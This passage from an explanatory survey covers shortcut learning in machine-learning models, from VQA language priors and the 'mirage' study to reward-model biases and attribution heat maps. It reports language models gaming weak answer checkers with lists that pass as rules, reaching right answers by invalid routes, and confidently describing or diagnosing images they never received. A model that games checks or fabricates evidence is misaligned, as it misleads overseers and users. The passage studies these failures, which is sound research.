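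Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder's questions in their training data, but they cannot confirm this because the companies do not publish those data. Part of the result could also reflect a reasonable assumption. Comparing the two probabilities is the correct method in the simplest causal arrangements, and a sensible person without the description might assume such an arrangement. That assumption does not explain the effect of "hard" or the above-chance scores when the numbers were missing.

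On CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' success on CLadder did not come from a general ability to reason about causes. But if superficial features that carry over from CLadder are enough to score 79%, CounterBench also contains giveaways, and a high score there would not have shown causal reasoning either.

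## Answering questions about images without using the image

Some models answer questions about pictures. A model can often predict the answer from the question alone, so it can score well while making little use of the picture, much as the hypothesis-only classifier labelled sentence pairs without the premise.

### Language priors

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task of visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and must answer in words. The dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the answers were easy to guess because questions with similar wording often had the same answer, a regularity called a language prior. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was right for 41% of questions starting "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those starting "How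 many". Answering "yes" to every question that started "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the images and rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, that wasn't there.

Goyal and colleagues built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2, to make guessing less useful. They showed online workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that reads only the question answers both members of such a pair identically, so it gets at most one right. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for instance when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow.

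A question-only model scored 48% on the original data and 43% when trained and tested on the balanced data. The drop was small because a guess can still be right for one picture in each pair. The best of three models that also used the pictures scored 60% on the original test and 54% on the balanced test. Training it on the balanced data, which had about twice as many examples, raised its balanced test score to 59%.

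VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", tests models on questions whose common answers differ from those in training. To build it, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43% on the ordinary split to 16%, and the strongest model's fell from 60% to 36%. Since the kinds of picture stayed the same, these results are good evidence that models relied on which answers were common in training, even when they had the picture.

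Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticizes researchers for designing almost all published VQA-CP methods specifically for that dataset's test set. Answers that are common in training are usually wrong in the test set, so a method can score higher by avoiding them without using the image any better.

### Describing absent images

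Today's vision-language models are usually large language models that also accept images, so they can draw on far more general knowledge when they guess. *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested what such models do when the image is missing and nobody mentions it. The team wrote 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them without images. A "mirage" is a response that describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

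All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such responses more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Gemini-3-Pro also gave diagnoses from medical images it had not received. Asadi and colleagues prompted it 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and photographs of moles. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming false diagnosis. However, the prompts falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to provide a diagnosis.

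The rate of mirages depends on the wording of the prompt and on how people access the model. An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the API, unless the prompt claimed to include an attachment. GPT-5 scored each response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

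*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses "mirage rate" differently, to mean the share of all test inputs that a filter wrongly passes on for an answer. A filter that passes everything has a mirage rate of 75%, because three quarters of the test inputs have a blank or unrelated image.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four leading models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with and without the images or video frames. They define

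$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

MMMU-Pro, for example, has 1,730 university-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (47.9%) correctly without the images and 76.0% correctly with them, so its mirage score is $47.9/76.0 \approx 63\%$. The models' average mirage scores across the six benchmarks were between 70% and 80%, and the medical benchmarks tended to have the highest scores.

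Part of each score comes from chance. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, which alone would give a mirage score of 33% in this example. Chance contributes more on yes/no questions. Asadi and colleagues stress that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images added, but on a yes/no benchmark, tossing a coin would usually produce the same result.

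GPT-5.1's 47.9% is still well above chance. Some questions contain clues or have answers that a model can guess from general knowledge, and it may have seen other questions in its training data. The prompts also named the benchmark, which by itself raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on two of the medical and scientific benchmarks.

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the image was missing without warning. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction lowered accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. The instruction also asked for a guess with a reason, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, asking a model to guess can miss questions it could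 answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA. ReXVQA is a large benchmark about chest X-rays, and they removed the X-rays for training. On the benchmark's private test set, the model beat all the leading image-and-text models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

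Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions during its original training. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which wording. Its cues were all in the text, whereas the pneumonia classifiers used hospital markers in the X-rays. The radiologists, unlike the model, presumably had not practiced on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA does not measure the ability to read X-rays, but it is little evidence of how the leading models reached their answers.

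### Testing whether the image matters

As with the hypothesis-only tests, a high score without images does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. A model asked for the colour of a banana will probably answer "yellow" with or without a picture of a yellow banana. A counterfactual test would replace that picture with one of a green banana and check whether the answer changes to "green".

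*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simpler version for medical questions, which compares the model's answers when it is given the real image, a grey square, and a random image from the same benchmark. If accuracy is the same with the real image and a random one, the real image isn't helping. The paper also proposes measuring how often swapping the image changes the answer. A change suggests that the image has some influence, but the model may still be using it badly.

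Matched pairs show more clearly whether a model uses the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses pairs of computer-drawn scenes that differ in one fact relevant to the answer, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both scenes. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores zero, as the tested models did when the images were removed. On 600 pairs about the coordinates of named points, with the images included, a seven-billion-parameter model got both answers right in 77% of pairs and a three-billion-parameter model in 46%, so both were using the image on this task.

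Models may still use only a small part of what an image contains. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. A vision-language model first converts the picture into "image tokens", each a list of numbers that corresponds roughly to one patch of the picture. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of these tokens, two of their models lost only about 3% in accuracy.

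This could mean that the models barely need the picture, but the remaining tokens may contain much of the information from the removed ones, because an earlier part of the network mixes information between patches before producing the tokens. Deciding whether a picture contains a car may also take little detail. When Lan and colleagues removed the image completely, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, where 50% is chance, so the models clearly used the image. A model that falls from 96% to 50% still has a mirage score of 52%, so that ratio can be misleading for yes/no questions.

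Lan and colleagues also took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object in the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% before. The black shape may have revealed the object, and blacking out a rectangle around it lowered the figure to 74%. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some edits may have left traces of the original object, but the results suggest that the models often inferred it from the background.

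Adding "unknown" as a third option did little to stop the models from answering without evidence. With no image, six of seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image, so they were able to use the option.

Another benchmark seems at first to contradict the high scores without images. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Some rewrote the original question, while the hardest were based on the image alone. Six models with public parameters scored about 1% to 9% without the images. On the hardest questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0% with the image and 3.9% without it.

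Several differences from the Stanford tests could explain these low scores. The new questions asked for a written answer, so random guessing earned little, and the models were smaller. Singla and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models without images, partly because of the cost. A model would also score zero if it replied that it had no image, so a low score does not prove that the question contained no clues.

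All 11 models did worse on the new questions than on the originals, probably just because the new questions were harder. Singla and colleagues link the drop to reliance on the text, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions with the image and only 8.7% without it, so the text alone cannot have produced most of its right answers. The new questions were also hard to write correctly, and human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's answers to the hardest ones.

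### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute while processing an input. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from these numbers whether a response given with the image present was a mirage.

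Nobody can directly observe whether a model's response relied on the image, so Ben-Levi and colleagues asked each question with and without it. They labelled the response "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it had none. They left out most other cases as ambiguous.

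These labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image. A model that examines a yellow banana and answers "yellow" gets the mirage label if it would also have guessed "yellow" without the image. The other label mainly reflects how the model responds to a missing image. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other labelling schemes and rejected them because the probes became less accurate, although labels that are easier to predict do not necessarily better reflect whether the model used the image.

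To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for cases where a small change in wording changed the label. Simple probes of the signal passed between layers, trained on these pairs, were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that read only the words of the response scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but in one case by only about one percentage point, so differences in wording could explain part of their success.

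Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%, but the same comparison defined the labels, which may have made them easier to predict. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) avoids this problem by probing for whether the input image is valid, which the researchers know for certain. This is a different target, because a model can detect that the image is valid without using it to answer.

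Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize, based on differences between benchmarks, that mirages come from two mechanisms. The model either answers from the text alone or forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Testing this would require changing the supposed representation and checking whether the answer changes.

### Removing questions that models can guess

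Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for making existing benchmarks depend more on images. It gives every model being compared the questions without the images and removes each question that at least one model answers correctly. It then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with images, before and after cleaning.

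| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks after cleaning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but this is weak evidence that cleaning corrects rankings, because only about five questions separated them on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and about ten on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM.

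B-Clean also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ of the questions. Cleaning could therefore remove more than half of a benchmark whose questions contained no clues, and this share would grow with each model added. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores depend on which models take part, and advise against using them as absolute measures or to judge other models.

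The lower scores after cleaning do not measure how much the original scores depended on guessing, either. Cleaning keeps the questions that all the models guessed wrong, including those where the text points to a wrong answer. Questions with misleading text are unusually hard for a model that sensibly combines text and image.

The cleaned scores provide some evidence that the models used the images. GPT-5.1 answered none of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, but 67% of them correctly with images. Random variation between runs could explain some of that gain, but probably not most. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the three models scored between 15% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so there is little sign that the images helped on those questions.

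## Shortcuts learned from rewards and answer checkers

The models described so far mostly learned from inputs with fixed labels, so any surface cue had to be in the input. Developers also train language models by reward. The model writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The surface cue can then be a property of the model's own output, such as its length. Unlike an image classifier, which cannot add grass to a photo of a cow, a language model can produce this cue itself by writing longer answers, so the cue is easier to exploit.

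The scores mostly come from reward models or automatic checks. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses to predict which response they would prefer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of automatic checks, such as comparing its final answer with a known solution. Either kind of score can reward the wrong thing, much as the points in an Atari pinball game rewarded an agent for nudging the table.

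### Length, tone and agreement

Each training example for a reward model has a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a person chose, and a response $y_l$ that the person rejected. With $r$ for the reward model's score, standard training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the logistic loss from the worked example, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. If people usually chose the longer response, scoring longer responses higher lowers the loss, whether or not length was the reason for their choice. A second stage of training adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The model can raise its score by writing longer responses.

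People's ratings rise with length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. But longer responses often contain more useful information, so this association does not show that length is a surface cue. *PRISM-X* (2026) also notes that in longer conversations, people may prefer a model because it writes more, or they may draw more text out of a model they already like. Reward models that score each step of reasoning provide better evidence. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a finding that these models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

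Agreement with the user is a weak cue to which response people prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses were only slightly more validating on average, and that the effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In one dataset, where people chose among four responses, they chose the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. This counts against the idea that people teach models to flatter simply by rewarding flattery. However, if most users in the data make valid claims, people will reward agreement for a good reason, and the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general.

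Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to remove several such cues at once. They count a response's characters and measure how varied its vocabulary is, and they have GPT-4o rate other features, such as how much the response flatters the user. With $\Delta r$ for the difference in scores and $\Phi_j$ for feature $j$, their loss is

$$-\,\text{average of } \log \sigma(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

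$K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ greatly. Subtracting $K$ requires the reward model to have a slightly wider margin on pairs with similar features. The last term penalizes any correlation between the scores and a feature. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two changes.

Ye and colleagues then measured how scores correlated with response features on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle differences in content and style. A standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and flattery, while the new model's correlations were all close to zero. Training directly penalized such correlations, so this result mainly confirms that the penalty worked. Zero also may not be the right target, because if longer responses are better on average, scores that track quality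 will correlate with length.

Accuracy in identifying the better response is more informative, and its gains were small. The new model scored 71.0% on RM-Bench and 87.8% on RewardBench, another standard test, compared with 70.1% and 87.0% for the next best models. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, it scored 46.9%, while the best other model scored 53.0%.

### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

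A program that checks answers can accept a response that fails the task, even though flattery does not affect it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls these responses "accepted errors". Training reinforces them exactly as it does correct ones. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the checker tests less than the task requires. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that distinguishes the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker usually tests only whether the output gives each train its correct label. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it contains no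 rule and would be useless for labelling a new train.

The researchers separate the two by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names does not. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the check on the original problem but fails on the renamed one. The table shows results on 1,000 problems, a quarter of them in the hardest tier.

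| Model | RLVR training | Shortcuts | Hardest problems solved with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | presumed | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | presumed | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumed | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | presumed | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 0 | 7% |
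| GPT-4.5 Preview | presumed not | 0 | 2% |

The flawed check would have reversed the ranking of GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 on the hardest problems. GPT-5 Nano gave 184 shortcuts in 250 attempts, so it would have scored about 77%, well above GPT-5. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini produced more shortcuts but also many more real rules.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models with RLVR training. The comparison between models only partly supports this. OpenAI has not confirmed how it trained GPT-5, two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts despite their RLVR training, and GPT-5 Nano alone produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts. The two 32B OLMo models are a closer comparison because the newer one had more of the same training. It took 13 shortcuts, while the older one took none.

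The strongest evidence is a controlled experiment. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and the other with a checker that renames the objects first. They tracked the first copy's reward from both checkers, each with a maximum of 10. The two rewards rose together until about step 250 and then separated, and by the end the ordinary checker's reward was about 3.5 points higher. The second copy showed almost no gap. Only the checker differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that a weak check can cause the behaviour, at least in a small model on one kind of problem.

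Some outputs present the list of names as a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because it was instructed to give one.

Renaming also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. An output that identified each eastbound train by its full description would still pass after the renaming, and only new trains could expose it. Ideally, a developer would find such weaknesses before training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven kinds of weakened checker while an exact checker scored every output. They report that an audit of the weak checker, together with a short trial run, predicts how training will go wrong.

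### Right answers by invalid routes

Many benchmarks for mathematics and science also check only the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how models reached their answers on olympiad problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. In one case a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out.

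Ren and colleagues had three language models vote on whether a solution had replaced the essential reasoning with guessing, searching or unsupported recall. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Of the answers to hard problems that were marked correct, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length before answering, so heavy training on checked answers cannot be the only cause of these invalid solutions.

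To measure the judges' errors, specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions. The judges wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions and missed 39% of the invalid ones. Ren and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, but that does not follow for every model. With those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are invalid, since

$$\frac{0.17}{0.17 + 0.39} \approx 0.30.$$

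The labelled sample contained extra suspicious solutions, so the error rates may differ outside it. A separate correction based on an earlier judge raised the estimates. The lowest rates could still be too high.

The researchers also tested instructions that discourage invalid routes and let a model decline to answer. The mildest version explained how the answers would be graded. The strictest told the model to plan its derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The table shows averages over three models, as percentages of all answers.

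| Instruction | Correct | Correct and valid | Invalid route | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Grading rule explained | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Plan first, mark guesses | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

The strictest instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the original score depended on shortcuts, because the models mostly declined to answer instead of finding valid solutions. But the instruction also reduced valid answers, which accounts for 3.4 of those points. The milder instruction nearly halved the use of invalid routes without reducing valid answers, and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

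### Tags that trigger searches

A shortcut can also affect how a model reaches a correct answer. Some language models can use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs Python code, and training often rewards them only for the final answer. An unnecessary search then does not lower the reward as long as the answer is right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, every factual question began with a label that looked like a web index number. The label said nothing about whether a search was necessary. The researchers then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the label and computed

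$$\Delta\text{Search} = \text{search rate with the label} - \text{search rate without it}.$$

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the label raised the search rate by 39.2 points, from 0.9% to 40.1%. Before this training, the label had almost no effect. Accuracy was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the change. A tag that read "reference" raised the search rate by 20.1 points.

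The reverse experiment attached tags associated with code to the mathematics problems, then measured how often the model used Python needlessly on factual questions. The tags had little effect. On new questions from the same factual dataset, a tag that read "code" changed that rate by 0.7 points.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference partly by what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. This fits how reward training works. The label was present each time searching earned a reward, so as those rewards increased, training could strengthen the link between the label and searching. Using Python earned little additional reward, so training had less to link to its label.

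The tag's meaning mattered too. When the researchers attached the code tags to the factual questions, where the model had learned to search, needless searches on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. Attaching search tags to the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python use. A shortcut formed only where the model had learned to use the tool and the tag suggested that tool. The role of learning is still a hypothesis, because nobody repeated the test on a model trained until it had also mastered Python. Each result also comes from a single run of 30 training steps.

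The strength of the correlation also mattered. With a tag about answer format, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the tagged training examples were search questions, but did not rise when 70% were. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the needless searches.

### Settling on an answer too early

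A renaming test works only if someone suspects which detail the model is using. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for a more general sign. A model that works through a problem should become more confident as it goes, whereas one that takes its answer from a hint may be confident from the start and then write reasoning that leads to that answer.

Their detector interrupts the model after each step of its reasoning and makes it begin its final answer. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of each possible next word or word fragment $i$ after step $t$, the model's certainty is

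$$c_t = \sum_i p_t(i) \log p_t(i).$$

The measure is zero when the model is sure what comes next and negative when several continuations are plausible. High certainty throughout the reasoning counts as evidence of a shortcut. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities but not to the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested it when the prompt attributed the answer to a professor, when training had taught the model to find the answer hidden in the prompt, and when the checker used in training had a flaw, such as accepting any multiple of 5. They called an answer a shortcut if it passed with the hint or flaw present but failed when the hint or flaw was removed. The problems were hard, so some genuine solutions may have failed the second time by chance.

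Across three small models, the detector's AUC was 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 on questions about computer code. This means that, given one shortcut and one honest solution, it ranked them wrongly 5% to 22% of the time on mathematics and 23% to 36% of the time on code. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.73 to 0.95 on mathematics and 0.63 to 0.80 on code. If half the solutions were shortcuts, flagging every solution would give an F1 of 0.67, so the lowest results on code are poor. GPT-4o, which judged the written reasoning alone, did worse in every setting, but this doesn't settle whether such text can reveal a shortcut.

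### Efficient methods that look like shortcuts

When a model settles on an answer early, that is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the model used a shortcut, because the model may know a quick and valid method. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems, so their results give little indication of how often the detector would flag honest answers to easy problems.

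Checking the reasoning for incorrect steps is not reliable either. A checker that Ren and colleagues tried flagged 53% of sound solutions for small slips and passed 15% of invalid ones. They instead ask whether the method replaced the step that the problem was meant to test, whether it avoided the ability in question, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer. Trying out candidates can be valid when the solution rules out the alternatives, which the thallium solution did not do. In another chemistry problem, a model derived an equation relating the masses in an unknown salt, tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to exclude the other candidates.

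One of Ren and colleagues' examples is harder to classify. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, searched the primes nearby and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the problem called for number theory. Yet a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer is correct.

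A counterfactual test can tell these cases apart by changing what a suspected shortcut depends on while keeping what a valid method needs. An answer that lists individual trains fails when the trains are renamed, and a model that copied a hint fails when the hint is removed. The prime search would still work on the product of any other six consecutive primes of similar size, so it is a general method for that kind of problem, even if it doesn't test the model's knowledge of number theory.

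## Tracing a decision back to parts of the input

A counterfactual test requires someone to guess which detail of the input to change. Attribution methods are meant to help with that guess by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts may be words, image patches or single pixels, and colouring an image by its scores produces a heat map. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse" and the heat map is brightest over some printing in the corner, someone can erase the printing and see whether the answer changes.

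"Contributed" can mean several things, though, and the main methods define it differently.

### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the model's output $f(z)$ for every copy $z$. It then fits a linear formula $g$ that predicts those outputs from which patches are visible, by minimizing

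$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted $w_i$ is the score for patch $i$, and LIME reports only a few patches so that a person can take in the result. A linear formula is a poor description of a whole neural network, but it may be accurate enough for small changes to one picture.

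Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are parts of the input and the winnings are the model's score. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when part $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big],$$

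where $B$ is the set of parts already present and $v$ is the model's score when only those parts are visible.

A photograph shows a horse and has a source tag in the corner. Its "horse" score might be 0.9 with both present, 0.7 with only the tag, 0.5 with only the horse, and 0.1 with neither.

| Order | Rise from the tag | Rise from the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
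| Horse first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 parts, an exact calculation needs the model's score for more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of them.

If all four versions of the photograph count equally, LIME's best-fitting linear formula also gives the tag 0.5 and the horse 0.3. If each missing part halves a version's weight, these values fall to about 0.47 and 0.27. They are then closer to the effect of removing one part from the original photograph, which lowers the model's score by 0.4 for the tag and 0.2 for the horse. Whoever runs LIME chooses how quickly the weight falls, so two people can get different explanations of the same decision.

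Both methods also need a way to remove part of the input, such as covering it with a grey patch. A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the patches themselves. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds had a similar side effect in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids altered pictures by using the network's own calculations. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit shares out its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

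$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j, \qquad \sum_{\text{pixels } p} R_p = f(x).$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, typically the activation of unit $i$ times the weight connecting the two. In the equation on the right, the pixel scores add up to the output $f(x)$ because each step only divides the score it receives.

Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 8, with 6 coming from hidden unit A and 2 from hidden unit B. Unit A received three quarters of its input from the tag and the rest from the horse, while unit B received all of its input from the horse. The tag's relevance is then $6 \times 0.75 = 4.5$ and the horse's is $1.5 + 2 = 3.5$, which add up to the original score of 8.

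The scores can total 8 and still be wrong, since many other divisions would give the same total. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses several versions of the rule. Some treat positive and negative contributions differently, and one splits relevance evenly. The even split also preserves the total, but it cannot show which of the units sharing the relevance mattered more.

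An older approach colours each pixel by the gradient, which is how much a small change in that pixel would change the output. This measures sensitivity, and Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it does not explain the score the model gave. They compared gradient maps with LRP maps on a network playing Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. After long training, the network aimed for the edges of the wall to open a tunnel, and the LRP maps increasingly marked the tunnel. The gradient maps mostly marked the area around the ball and never the tunnel.

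### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was an older Fisher-vector classifier, which summarizes small edge patterns across the picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a neural network that had first been trained on ImageNet. The two were about equally good at ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, with average precision of 80% and 82%.

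The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted mainly a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

The heat map only suggested that the tag mattered, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it "horse".

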